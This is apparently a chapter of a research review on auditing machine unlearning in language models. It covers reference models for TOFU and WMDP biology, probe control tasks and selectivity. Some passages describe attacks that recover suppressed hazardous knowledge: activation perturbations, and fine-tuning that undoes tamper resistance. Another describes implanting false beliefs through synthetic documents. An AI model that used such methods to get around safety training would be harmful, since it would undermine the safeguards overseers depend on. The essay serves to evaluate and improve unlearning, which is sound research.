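When a language model cannot be retrained from scratch, one option is to teach it something new and then make it forget that. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each. GPT-4 wrote them from attributes that Maini and colleagues fixed in advance, such as birthplace, birth year, genre and the parents' professions. An early draft of 50 authors without these attributes was full of patterns that a model could guess. Most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles often used words like "echoes", "shadows" and "tides".

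The original model is a language model, such as Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned for five passes over all 200 authors. The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 of them. The reference models start from the same base model and go through the same fine-tuning without the forgotten authors. They are called retain99, retain95 and retain90 after the percentage of the data they keep. The splits are nested, so an auditor has to pick the reference that matches the forget set. For example, retain99 was trained on 18 of the 20 authors that retain90 was not.

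These models skip the forget data only in the last stage of training, so they may have learned it earlier, as the vision transformer did with most of the forgotten classes during pretraining. TOFU avoids this problem by using fictional authors, whom no base model can have read about. The models also take little compute to train. Maini and colleagues ran all their experiments on two GPUs. An auditor can thus train enough of them to see how much a never-trained model's score varies. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) used 30 models trained with the forgotten authors and 30 trained without them to test 20 unlearning metrics, including its own.

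A model that was never trained on data about an author still gets part of the answers about that author right. Maini and colleagues score answers with ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the correct answer's words that the model's answer contains in the same order. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before any training on TOFU data and 0.98 afterwards. Phi-1.5, a smaller model, went from 0.44 to 0.87.

Much of the initial score probably comes from the wording. One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in, and the answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that said "Romance" instead would still match eight of the ten words. The names also provide clues to some facts. GPT-4 made up each name to suit the author's birthplace, gender and birth year, and every question contains the full name, so a probe could predict birthplaces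 better than chance for authors the model had never encountered.

The retain models have a further advantage over the base model, because they have learned from the other authors what a typical TOFU answer looks like. Maini and colleagues' own test seems to pick this up. For each question $q$ they compute a *truth ratio*,

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}},$$

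where $\tilde{a}$ is a reworded correct answer, the $\hat{a}_i$ are five wrong answers in the same form, and $|a|$ is an answer's length in tokens. A low ratio means that the model favours the truth. They then compare the ratios of two models with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A small p-value means that two models of the same kind would rarely differ this much.

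On the questions about the 20 forgotten authors, the original model differs from retain90 ($p \approx 10^{-19}$). The base model also differs from retain90 ($p = 0.003$), although neither has seen these authors. The same comparison between base and retain models gives $p = 0.03$ with ten forgotten authors and $p = 0.17$ with two, but the test with two has only 40 questions. The retain models are hard to tell apart from one another, with p-values between 0.77 and 0.99. Maini and colleagues describe the base and retain models as indistinguishable on forgotten authors, but the p-values of 0.003 and 0.03 are below the 0.05 threshold they use elsewhere. An auditor who used the base model as the zero point could mistake the effect of learning about *other* authors for leftover knowledge of the forgotten ones.

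### Do fine-tuned facts behave like pretrained ones?

TOFU covers only facts that the model learned during fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues call this a limitation by design, since it gives them full control over what the model has seen. The benchmark represents the case they had in mind, a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article, reasonably well. It represents virology less well, because a language model learns virology from a very large number of documents that phrase the same facts differently and connect them to the rest of biology.

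*Believe It or Not* (2025) has some direct evidence on the difference. The researchers implanted false facts in language models by fine-tuning on synthetic documents, then trained probes to tell the implanted facts from genuine knowledge. In a version that made the implanted facts easier to spot, the probe identified some, but many still passed as genuine. The researchers suspect the probe was relying on a quirk of the synthetic documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

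Fine-tuned facts can be stored much like pretrained ones, but they can also carry traces of the fine-tuning. This doesn't harm TOFU's reference, because the retain models were fine-tuned on text in the same style. But the traces may make an unlearning method look better than it is if it works by finding and suppressing whatever is distinctive about recently added text. Training order is another reason for doubt. Yu and colleagues found that the effect of gradient ascent depends on it, and TOFU's facts are always learned last. A result on TOFU is therefore good evidence about how a method handles TOFU-like facts, but nobody can say with confidence whether it overstates or understates how well the method works on other facts.

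The same design can work with hazardous material. *DANGERLENS* (2026) starts from one raw model, gives one copy safety training, and exposes another copy to harmful examples before giving it the same safety training. The two copies behave similarly afterward, so an auditor can look for internal differences caused by the exposure. The unexposed copy is a clean reference only for the added examples, because it may still hold whatever the raw model learned about the subject in pretraining.

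### Models pretrained on filtered data

The closest substitute for a retrained language model is one that a developer pretrained after filtering the target subject out of the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford did this for the biology covered by WMDP. Their models all share one architecture and were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then a final 50 billion with more scientific and instructional text.

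The *strong filter* dropped every document with two or more terms from a list of 6,178 keywords. This removed 8.42% of documents from the first stage and 9.36% from the second. The *weak filter* was the same in the first stage, but in the second stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and removed only 4.96%. Training for the filtered models repeated a little of the remaining data to make up for what was removed.

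Before testing the models, O'Brien and colleagues checked whether WMDP's biology questions could be answered without the knowledge they test. Picking the longest option gives 46% accuracy, and three large language models that were given only the options scored between 50% and 55%. The team set aside the 405 questions that all three models got right from the options alone, which they call shortcut questions, and kept the other 868 as a "robust" set. They also made a *cloze* version, which doesn't list the options and checks which of the four answers the model rates most probable. This version has 1,076 questions, because some questions, such as those with "both A and C" as an option, don't work without the list.

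| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models score about 34% on the robust questions, nine points above chance, and about 25% on the cloze version, which is chance. The extra nine points more likely come from comparing the options and ruling some out than from hazardous knowledge that slipped through the filter, which should have raised the cloze score too. A probe on the last token of a four-option question also reads activations that reflect all the options, so on this benchmark 34% is a more realistic score than 25% to expect from a model never trained on the hazardous material.

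The screening for shortcuts also removed some questions that measure knowledge of virology. Filtering virology out of the training data with the strong filter cut accuracy by 24 points on the shortcut questions and by 8.5 points on the robust ones. Accuracy on the shortcut questions wouldn't have fallen so much if a model could answer them just by picking the longest option. Sometimes only one of the four options describes something real, and a model that knows the subject can pick it without seeing the question. It's therefore worth reporting results on both sets.

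O'Brien and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the filtered models were just worse at exams. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice items, after removing the biology with the same keyword list. Both gained about two points on the robust questions, so the roughly ten-point gap between them remained. The filtered models lacked the facts but could still read, and they answered hazardous-biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

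One attack by O'Brien and colleagues, who fitted no probes, resembles a probe because it learns from labelled examples. They optimised a perturbation of the activations at five layers to make the model answer 32 questions correctly, then tested it on other questions. It was surprisingly effective on the filtered models in the multiple-choice format but failed in the cloze format. They speculate that it taught the models general heuristics for multiple-choice questions. If 32 labelled questions are enough for that, a probe fitted on several hundred could well score above chance on a filtered model.

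The models are public and include versions of the unfiltered model that went through *circuit breaking*, a method that pushes the activations on harmful text away from their original directions. So anyone can run the full comparison on hazardous biology by fitting the same probe on the original model (unfiltered), an unlearned one (unfiltered, then circuit-broken) and one never trained on the hazardous material (filtered). This tests the unlearning method but doesn't provide a reference for anyone else's model.

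### How clean is a filtered model?

Filters remove both too much and too little. On test sets of labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% to 58% of what it flagged was hazardous. Its terms include "memory B cells" and "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells), which belong to ordinary medicine. A strongly filtered model therefore also lacks some general biology, and may score lower on the probe than a model that lacks only the hazardous part. The auditor would then overstate how much the unlearned model still knows. The 98% was measured mostly on scientific papers and rewrites of them, so relevant text in other forms may have got through, which would make the reference score too high.

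*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters more precisely by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, which gives a better trade-off between what the model loses and what it keeps. The paper still calls filtering a blunt instrument, because its classifier looks for tokens related to the dangerous subject, which aren't the same as the tokens that make a model more dangerous.

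Slow relearning also doesn't confirm that a filtered model is ignorant, because relearning depends on more than what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology text, far longer than models with safeguards added after training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) applied a transformation to O'Brien and colleagues' models that changes the weights but not the outputs. With one setting, the strongly filtered model ended its fine-tuning 8.7 points more accurate on WMDP biology than without the transformation. With another, the unfiltered model ended 17.3 points less accurate.

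Training can also suppress knowledge of a subject more than filtering alone does. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pretrained models on a corpus without medical text and added occasional steps of gradient ascent to suppress medical knowledge. At one billion parameters, the suppressed model needed over 20 times as much medical text as the filtered one to catch up with an unfiltered model. The filtered model is the better reference for an audit, because the suppressed model's training targeted the knowledge being tested. A low score from the suppressed model therefore doesn't show how a model would perform if it had never been trained on the subject.

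### A different model, or one with an earlier cutoff

Most auditors lack the resources for either route and will use an existing model. Suppose someone wants a reference for Zephyr-7B, which scored 63.7% on WMDP biology before unlearning, and picks O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model, which is about the same size and scored 39.9%. The gap is 24 points, but their unfiltered model scored only 52.8%, so about 11 of those points are unrelated to filtering. They come from Zephyr being more capable, and perhaps from differences in how the two teams ran the test.

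A linear probe has about twice as many parameters on a model whose activations are twice as wide, so it has more freedom to fit the data. If one model has 32 layers and the other has 80, there is no obvious way to match their layers.

*LUMOS* shows how far the zero point can move even within one family of models. It tested three sizes of OLMo 2, whose training data is public, on questions about events after the models' release. On 524 questions about current events, the models' accuracy rose with size, from 32.9% at 7 billion parameters to 36.4% at 13 billion and 43.8% at 32 billion. None of the models could have read about the events, so the larger ones were better at guessing. The linear probe's score fell with size, from 64.3 to 59.5 to 51.1, where 50 is about chance. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the probe's score on the largest model from 51.1 to 70.3. A zero point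 borrowed from another model could therefore be off by ten points or more, and an auditor has to at least use the same prompt for both models.

An earlier knowledge cutoff guarantees only that a model lacks information that first appeared after the cutoff. A model from 2023 can't contain information about who won an election in 2025, so it is a good reference for auditing that fact. It is no use for most of virology, which was in textbooks long before 2023. An early cutoff can still rule out memorised test questions. O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3 in their screening for this reason, since its reported cutoff of December 2023 is before WMDP's release in March 2024.

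Probing the audited model on facts from after its own cutoff avoids the problem of mismatched models, but the questions are then mismatched. In *LUMOS*, a language model wrote the seen questions from training documents, while the unseen ones come from news quizzes and Wikipedia's coverage of current events. The researchers removed every unseen question that any of the three models had answered correctly even once in 11 open-ended attempts. This guards against leaks, but as the researchers acknowledge, it selects for questions that these models fail, which probably makes the zero point too low.

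If a different model is all there is, an auditor can at least compare each model with itself first. *DANGERLENS* does something like this when it measures how much each model's vulnerability rises from its own baseline. For probes, let $A^{\text{target}}$ be the accuracy on the target subject and $A^{\text{other}}$ the accuracy on a subject that the unlearning left alone. Then

$$\text{adjusted excess} = \left(A^{\text{target}}_{\text{unlearned}} - A^{\text{other}}_{\text{unlearned}}\right) - \left(A^{\text{target}}_{\text{reference}} - A^{\text{other}}_{\text{reference}}\right).$$

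Suppose the unlearned model scores 45% on the target subject and 60% on the other subject, while the reference model scores 35% and 50%. The raw excess on the target is 10 points, but the unlearned model also leads by 10 points on the other subject, so the adjusted excess is zero. This adjustment assumes that a difference in general ability changes both scores by the same number of points, which is roughly true at best.

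### Choosing a substitute

| Substitute | What matches the original model | What doesn't | Cost | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on invented facts, minus the forget set | Architecture, pretraining, recipe | The facts are unlike pretrained knowledge | Low: a short fine-tuning run | Little on the invented facts; unknown for pretrained knowledge |
| Pretrained on filtered data | Architecture, recipe, amount of text | Related knowledge the filter also removed; target text it missed | Very high, unless a public pair will do | Overstates leftover knowledge if the filter is too broad; understates it if the filter leaks |
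| Different model of similar size | The questions | Architecture, width, data, general ability | Only the probing | Overstates leftover knowledge if the reference is the weaker model; understates it if stronger |
| Model with an earlier cutoff | The questions | As above, and it works only for dated facts | Only the probing | Usually overstates, because older models tend to be weaker |
| Same model, questions from after its cutoff | The whole model | The questions | Writing new questions | Depends on which questions are harder |

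### When there is no reference model

It is still possible to estimate a floor by hand. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) does this for the cybersecurity part of WMDP. The researchers read a sample of 128 questions and judged that 20 of them didn't test dangerous knowledge at all (one asks which command changes a file's permissions). The model, Gemma 2 9B, started with 58% accuracy. If perfect unlearning left it at that level on the 20 harmless questions and at chance on the other 108, it would score

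$$\frac{0.25 \cdot 108 + 0.58 \cdot 20}{128} \approx 0.30.$$

A model that answered all the harmless questions correctly and guessed on the dangerous ones would have an expected accuracy of 0.37. An auditor can make the same estimate for a probe by using the original model's probe accuracy on the harmless questions. The estimate is probably too low, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did better than guessing on the dangerous biology questions. Still, it shows that 25% is the wrong target for this benchmark, even on generous assumptions.

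With only the original model for comparison, an auditor can measure how far the probe's accuracy fell and rank several unlearning methods applied to that model. If the accuracy didn't fall, the method removed nothing that this probe could read. But the auditor can't tell how much of the forget-set knowledge is left, because that depends on how the probe would score on a model never trained on the forget set. For example, a probe might score 64% on the original model and 45% on the unlearned one. If it would score 25% on a never-trained model, about half of the original excess over that baseline remains (20 points of 39). If it would score 40%, about a fifth remains (5 points of 24). Without a reference model, the auditor can report only the 19-point fall, together with that range.

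## Control tasks and selectivity

An auditor without a good reference model can still test the probe itself. The usual way is to train it on labels that someone made up after the language model was trained, so the model could not know them. If the probe predicts these labels nearly as well as the real answers, it could have learned the real answers from its own training labels too, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

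### Random labels for words

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked what high probe accuracy shows. Probes could already predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activations with about 97% accuracy. However, a word's identity is usually enough to predict its part of speech, since "the", for example, is almost always a determiner. A probe that can identify words from the activations could therefore memorise their labels from the training data, without using any grammatical information the model had computed.

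Their control task measures how well a probe can do exactly that. For part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags, it works as follows.

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw one tag at random for each word, using the frequencies of the tags in the real data.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with these labels, and score it on held-out sentences.

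If "dog" draws the tag for past-tense verbs, it counts as a past-tense verb everywhere. Grammar is no help, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its label. It can succeed on every test word that also occurred in the training sentences, and has to guess on the rest. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{real task}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control task}}.$$

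Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for dependency edge prediction, where the probe has to find the word that a given word depends on ("barked" for "dog" in "the dog barked"). Because the answer is a position and sentences differ in length, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word.

They ran both tasks on activations from the first contextual layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For tagging, they compared a linear probe with multilayer perceptrons (small neural networks) that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For dependency edges, the simplest probe was bilinear. It scored a pair of words with activations $h_i$ and $h_j$ by $h_j^\top A h_i$, where $A$ is a learned matrix.

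| Probe | Tagging | Control | Selectivity | Dependency edges | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | – | – | – |
| Bilinear | – | – | – | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Perceptron, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On tagging, the linear probe and the perceptrons are within 0.1 points of each other in accuracy and more than 21 points apart in selectivity. The perceptrons could memorise nearly the whole random dictionary, so their 97.3% would be possible even if ELMo had no notion of grammar beyond the identity of words. (In their discussion, Hewitt and Liang give the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7. In their table that figure belongs to a version trained with dropout, a form of regularisation.)

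A control accuracy of 71.2% shows how well the linear probe can do by memorising alone. The probe may still have relied on grammar for the real task, so selectivity doesn't measure what share of its accuracy came from grammar. The perceptron's selectivity of −0.7 on dependency edges makes its 92.3% accuracy poor evidence that ELMo encodes syntax, but doesn't show that ELMo lacks it.

### Shuffled labels on questions that appear once

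The obvious way to adapt control tasks to forgotten facts is to shuffle the correct answers among the benchmark's questions, retrain the probe and score it on held-out questions. On a benchmark like WMDP, where each question appears once, any probe will score at chance on this control.

Suppose each question gets one of four letters at random. Let $y$ be the random letter of a held-out question and $\hat{y}$ the probe's prediction. Nothing the probe has seen depends on $y$, so

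$$P(\hat{y} = y) = \sum_{k} P(\hat{y} = k)\, P(y = k) = \tfrac{1}{4} \sum_{k} P(\hat{y} = k) = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

Any probe, from a linear classifier to a neural network with a billion parameters, gets 25% on average, so selectivity is just the probe's accuracy minus chance, which the auditor already had. Hewitt and Liang's control avoids this problem because the same words appear in the training and test sentences. The probe learns the made-up tag for "dog" in training and can use it when "dog" appears again in the test sentences.

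In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained a probe to tell from the representations of two country names whether the countries share a border. Its accuracy was 81% to 87% across six models. As a control, they randomly permuted the labels ten times and got an average accuracy of 49% to 52%, which they note is expected of random binary classification. They report selectivities of 0.30 to 0.37. But permuting the labels removes a pattern in the data that a probe could exploit. Each country appears in many pairs, so a probe could learn from its training pairs that Germany has many neighbours and Iceland none. A control that kept this structure would assign each country to a random imaginary region and count two countries as neighbours if they share one.

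A shuffled control with a large error can also make a model look better than it is. For population, a numeric target, Liétard and colleagues reported the share of the control's error that the real probe avoids. Among the linear probes on countries, GPT-2's had the largest error of the six models but also the best score, 0.372, because its control's error was unusually large.

Shuffling is still useful because it keeps the answer frequencies. If C were correct on 40% of the questions, the control could reach 40% by always choosing C. But shuffling doesn't test whether a probe can learn the task on its own. This weakens the case that the attention probe in *Reasoning Theater* hadn't learned its task on its own. That probe scored near chance on random labels, but any probe would have done the same if a separate label was drawn for each question.

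### Random labels for TOFU's authors

A useful control for facts needs a unit that recurs, as words do. TOFU's invented authors meet this requirement because each has 20 questions. The largest forget set contains 20 of these authors.

1. Give each author one of four arbitrary labels, so that five authors share each label.
2. Attach the author's label to all 20 of their questions.
3. Train the probe on ten questions per author and test it on the other ten.

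Chance is 25%. A probe that recognises the author gets 100%, because it learns each author's label from the training questions and applies it to the others. The probe doesn't need anything the model learned about the author. Maini and colleagues told GPT-4 to put the author's full name in the question text, so the activations reflect the name even in a model that has never seen TOFU. If the probe can tell only 12 of the 20 authors apart and guesses on the rest, it scores

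$$\frac{12}{20} + \frac{8}{20} \cdot \frac{1}{4} = 0.70.$$

GPT-4 didn't always follow the instruction. One question, reproduced in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025), asks for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. Such questions are common enough that *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses them as a separate target set. It's best to leave them out of the control, because a probe that assigns such a question to the right author may be using the model's knowledge of who was born where, which the control is supposed to exclude.

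Suppose the real task is to predict which of four genres an author writes in. Genre is also fixed for each author, so with the same split the probe can learn from ten questions about Carmen Montenegro that she writes historical fiction and get the other ten right. An auditor can prevent this by putting different authors in the training and test sets. The invented numbers below show the pattern to look for.

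| Split | Genre | Random author labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same authors in training and test | 96% | 93% | 3 points |
| Different authors in training and test | 60% | 25% | 35 points |

A score 71 points above chance is nearly useless if the probe is trained and tested on the same authors. Testing on different authors puts the control back at chance by construction, which is the purpose of this split, because a memorised list of authors and genres can't help with authors who aren't on it. The 60% has to come from something the activations of different authors have in common. Ten authors are very few to train on, so the auditor could instead train on the 180 authors in the retain set and test on the 20 forgotten ones. But a low score would then be hard to interpret, since the unlearning method may have changed how the model represents the forgotten authors without removing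 the facts.

With only twenty authors, random labels can also correlate by chance with a real attribute, such as the authors' home continents, so it's worth drawing the labels several times and averaging the results.

Hewitt and Liang's control task doesn't carry over easily to WMDP. It is informative because the shortcut it tests, recognising the word, would also work on the real task. An auditor could give each virus in the WMDP questions a random label, and a probe that recognised viruses would do well on this control. But the real task is to pick the letter of the correct option, and knowing which virus a question is about isn't enough to do that.

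### Shuffling within groups

When an auditor knows which shortcut a probe might use, the control can preserve that shortcut and randomise everything else. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, for a probe unrelated to unlearning. They recorded a model's activations at every token while it reasoned step by step, then inserted each activation into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. The model answered correctly for 17% of the activations in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained a linear probe to predict from the activation alone whether inserting it would produce the right answer.

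Activations from early in the reasoning work more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by estimating how far along the reasoning a token is. The recurring unit is the position, and Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls around it:

- **One random label per position.** All activations at, say, token 40 get the same made-up label. The probe can solve this only by working out the position.
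- **Real labels shuffled within each position.** Every position keeps its true success rate, but which questions succeed becomes random. The probe can solve this only by predicting the success rate of each position.

They split the activations by question, so the training and test data shared positions but no questions. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random successful activation above a random failed one, with 0.5 as chance. The reported values are averages over 25 tasks.

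| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real, shuffled within position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The activations contain some information about position, since 0.615 is well above chance, but the success rates of positions explain only a little of the probe's performance on the real labels. On Qwen's causal judgement task, the real probe scored 0.524, slightly below the first control, so it had found almost nothing. When Mehrafarin and Konstas tested probes on tasks other than the one they were trained on, they used only the within-position control. The random position labels of one task are unrelated to those of another, so a control based on them would have scored at chance by construction.

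The same method would work on WMDP's biology questions, where picking the longest option gives 46% accuracy. An auditor could group the questions by which letter has the longest option, then shuffle the correct letters within each group. This would preserve only the link between length and correctness. A probe that can read the lengths of the options from the activations could reach about 46% on this control, compared with 25% if the letters were shuffled freely. The control covers only the shortcuts the auditor has thought of.

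### Models with random weights

Another control keeps the labels unchanged but replaces the model with an untrained one. The auditor gives the same architecture random weights and fits the probe to its activations. This model has learned nothing, so any accuracy the probe achieves comes from the input text and the probe's training labels.

A probe's accuracy on an untrained network depends on which parts of the network are random. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two contextual layers with an untrained version of the network. A linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on the untrained network, 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. The untrained network and the second layer differed more in selectivity, at 20.6 and 31.4, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising words. But the untrained network still received ELMo's trained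 word representations as input. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) reset all of GPT-2's parameters to random values. Their linear probe got 38.8% on a similar tagging task, compared with 89.6% on the trained GPT-2 and 12.6% for always choosing the most common tag. The two studies used different data and trained their probes differently, but most of the gap between 96.3% and 38.8% probably comes from the trained word representations.

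The control has also shown that optimising a prompt on facts about some people or places can help it predict facts about others. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) studied prompts optimised to get facts out of BERT, a language model that fills in blanks. For each type of fact, such as birthplace, an algorithm adjusts the prompt on about a thousand known examples and then tests it on other people or places. The paper's own method raised the share of facts that BERT got right on a standard benchmark from 42.2% to 48.6%. This doesn't show that BERT knew 6.4 percentage points more than previously thought, because some of the gain could come from patterns in the training examples.

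The training facts help a classifier predict the test facts even without access to BERT. Guessing the most common answer for each type of fact was right 17.3% of the time, and also using the words in the subject's name raised this to 24.6%. When the question was which organisation a body belongs to, the name raised accuracy from 2.2% to 59.6%, apparently because anything with "football" in its name tends to belong to FIFA. Shuffling the answers within each type of fact would have preserved the common answers but destroyed the clues in the names, so that control would have missed the accuracy gained from names.

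Zhong and colleagues tested whether optimised prompts exploit these regularities by optimising prompts for two versions of BERT, one with entirely random weights and one in which only the word representations were random. The prompts for the second model produced some correct "facts" that it couldn't have recalled properly. They warn that the fully random model is harder to optimise and may understate what a prompt can learn from its training data, so they also trained a randomly initialised BERT directly on the facts to get a better estimate.

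They then divided the test facts into easy ones, which the random controls could predict, and hard ones, which they couldn't. Their method beat earlier ones on both, so it was better at learning from the training data and at extracting facts stored in BERT. An auditor of an unlearned model can likewise report the probe's accuracy separately on the questions that a probe on random weights gets wrong. Correct answers on those questions are harder to attribute to the probe.

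A model with random weights can't stand in for a retrained one because it lacks the knowledge of language and biology that a retrained model has. It therefore sets too low a baseline for measuring what unlearning left behind.

### Testing on texts the probe has not seen

Memorised text needs a different design because the question is whether the model still encodes a particular passage, and there may be only one such passage to test. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) trained a probe to distinguish a memorised text, such as the opening of the MIT software licence, from a paraphrase of similar length and style that the model had not memorised. With one text and one paraphrase, the probe scored 100% on every model tested, because it could separate the two by their words alone.

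They therefore tested the probe on texts it hadn't seen. For Pythia-70M, a small open language model, they collected seven passages that it reproduces almost verbatim, four of them software licences, and wrote a paraphrase of each. They put 24 neutral phrases in front of every text for variety. At each layer they trained a linear probe on six of the pairs and tested it on the seventh, leaving out each pair in turn. A probe that succeeds on the left-out pair must have found something that memorised texts have in common.

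Two controls set the baseline for the probe's accuracy. One shuffles the training labels, and its accuracy stays near 50% everywhere, as expected. In the other, the probe has to separate the paraphrases from a second set of paraphrases, with no memorised text involved. Its accuracy in the middle layers reached roughly 70% in GPT-2 Medium and 80% in Mistral-7B. An auditor using only the shuffled labels would have mistaken 20 to 30 points of ordinary differences in wording for memorisation. Rupa and Andy subtract the second control's accuracy from the probe's and call the difference the memorisation-specific gap. Averaged over layers, it was 0.35 in Pythia-70M (with an eighth text added), 0.19 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 in Mistral-7B.

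On the seven texts, the average gap was 0.323 for the trained Pythia-70M and 0.188 for the same architecture with random weights, which had memorised nothing. Nearly three fifths of the average gap therefore doesn't come from training, and Rupa and Andy say that this control "is not a null". The paraphrases may be partly responsible. The MIT licence begins by granting permission, while both of its paraphrases begin by refusing it, so the control that compares one paraphrase with the other can't cancel that difference.

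The depth profile is more convincing. In the random network, the gap peaked at 0.327 in the first layer and fell to −0.042 in the sixth and last. In the trained network, it peaked at 0.643 in the fourth layer and was still 0.241 in the sixth. Rupa and Andy therefore base their claims on the deeper layers. Even in those layers, some of the signal comes from vocabulary. When they matched memorised and control continuations word for word as closely as they could, the probe's held-out accuracy was only 59% to 73%.

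#### Removing what the probe reads

Rupa and Andy also checked whether Pythia-70M needs the direction that the probe found in order to recite the texts. They took the probe's weights at the fourth layer, scaled them to a vector $\hat{w}$ of length one, and removed that direction from the activations during the model's computation:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

The gap at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model kept reciting the memorised texts. Their log-probability fell by 0.053 to 0.116 per token, so the model gave each correct token about 5% to 11% less probability. The log-probability of unrelated text fell by 0.025 per token.

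So a probe can detect a sign of memorisation that the model hardly uses to produce the memorised text. The result covers only one direction at one layer, and other information readable at the fourth layer may still matter for recall. The gap also partly recovered by the sixth layer, so later layers had rebuilt some of what the intervention removed.

#### The same probe after unlearning

The probe's accuracy hardly changed on unlearned versions of Pythia-70M. At the last layer, it was 0.929 for the original model and between 0.857 and 0.929 after four unlearning methods, although some of them had made the memorised texts far less probable. Rupa and Andy conclude that the methods don't reach the encoding, but the evidence for this is thin. With seven texts and seven paraphrases, 0.929 is 13 correct out of 14, and 0.857 is 12. When they shuffled the labels 200 times and took the best score from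 five layers each time, the 95th percentile was also 0.929.

A smaller experiment is better evidence because it compares the unlearned model with one that never learned the information. Rupa and Andy taught a tiny transformer nine secrets, then trained it to copy the outputs of a model that had never learned them. The transformer stopped producing the secrets, but the probe still scored 0.922 on it, compared with at most 0.661 on the model it had copied.

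Their own unlearning method trains the model until the memorised and control texts look alike along the probe's direction. After this training, a fresh probe at the last layer got every held-out text wrong. Rupa and Andy point out that flipping its predictions would get every text right, so an accuracy of 0% isn't a sign of erasure. They recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. Leave-one-out testing may contribute to such reversals. If training has made the averages of the two classes equal over all seven pairs, then any difference within the left-out pair is balanced by an opposite difference in the average of the other six. A probe that follows that average will get the left-out pair backwards, and the flipped score will overstate how much a probe could learn about a new text.

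### What control accuracy depends on

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as tasks that only the probe itself can learn. Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested this by repeating the random-tag control on both the trained GPT-2 and a GPT-2 with random weights. They used a linear probe, a perceptron and a *prefix*, which is a series of trainable vectors placed before the input to steer GPT-2 towards giving the tag as its next token.

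| Probe | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 7.66 |
| Perceptron | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 35.76 |

If the control task measured only the probe, accuracy on it would be the same for both models. The prefix's control accuracy instead drops from 74.48% to 7.66%, barely above the 6.58% from always choosing the most common tag. The two controls also lead to different conclusions about which probe to trust. The prefix is the worst of the three by selectivity but the best on the random GPT-2, because it got only 13.14% on the *real* tags there, while the perceptron got 47.89%.

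GPT-2 can't have stored tags that someone drew at random years after its training, but it does encode which word it is reading, and the word determines the tag. A control score therefore measures how easily a probe can identify the recurring unit, such as a word or an author, from a model's activations. Unlearning can change this. RMU, for instance, pushes activations on forgotten subjects towards one fixed vector, which could make the authors in a forget set harder to tell apart. Suppose a probe scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random author labels in the original model, and 70% and 45% after unlearning. Real accuracy has fallen by 25 points, yet selectivity has risen from 5 to 25 points. This makes selectivity hard to compare across models, so an auditor should always report both accuracies as well.

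The more serious objection for unlearning is that selectivity can't distinguish facts that survived unlearning from answers inferred from general knowledge. The control task's random labels are unrelated to what the question means. Surviving facts and general knowledge, which unlearning was never meant to remove, therefore both help the probe on the real task but not on the control, so both raise selectivity.

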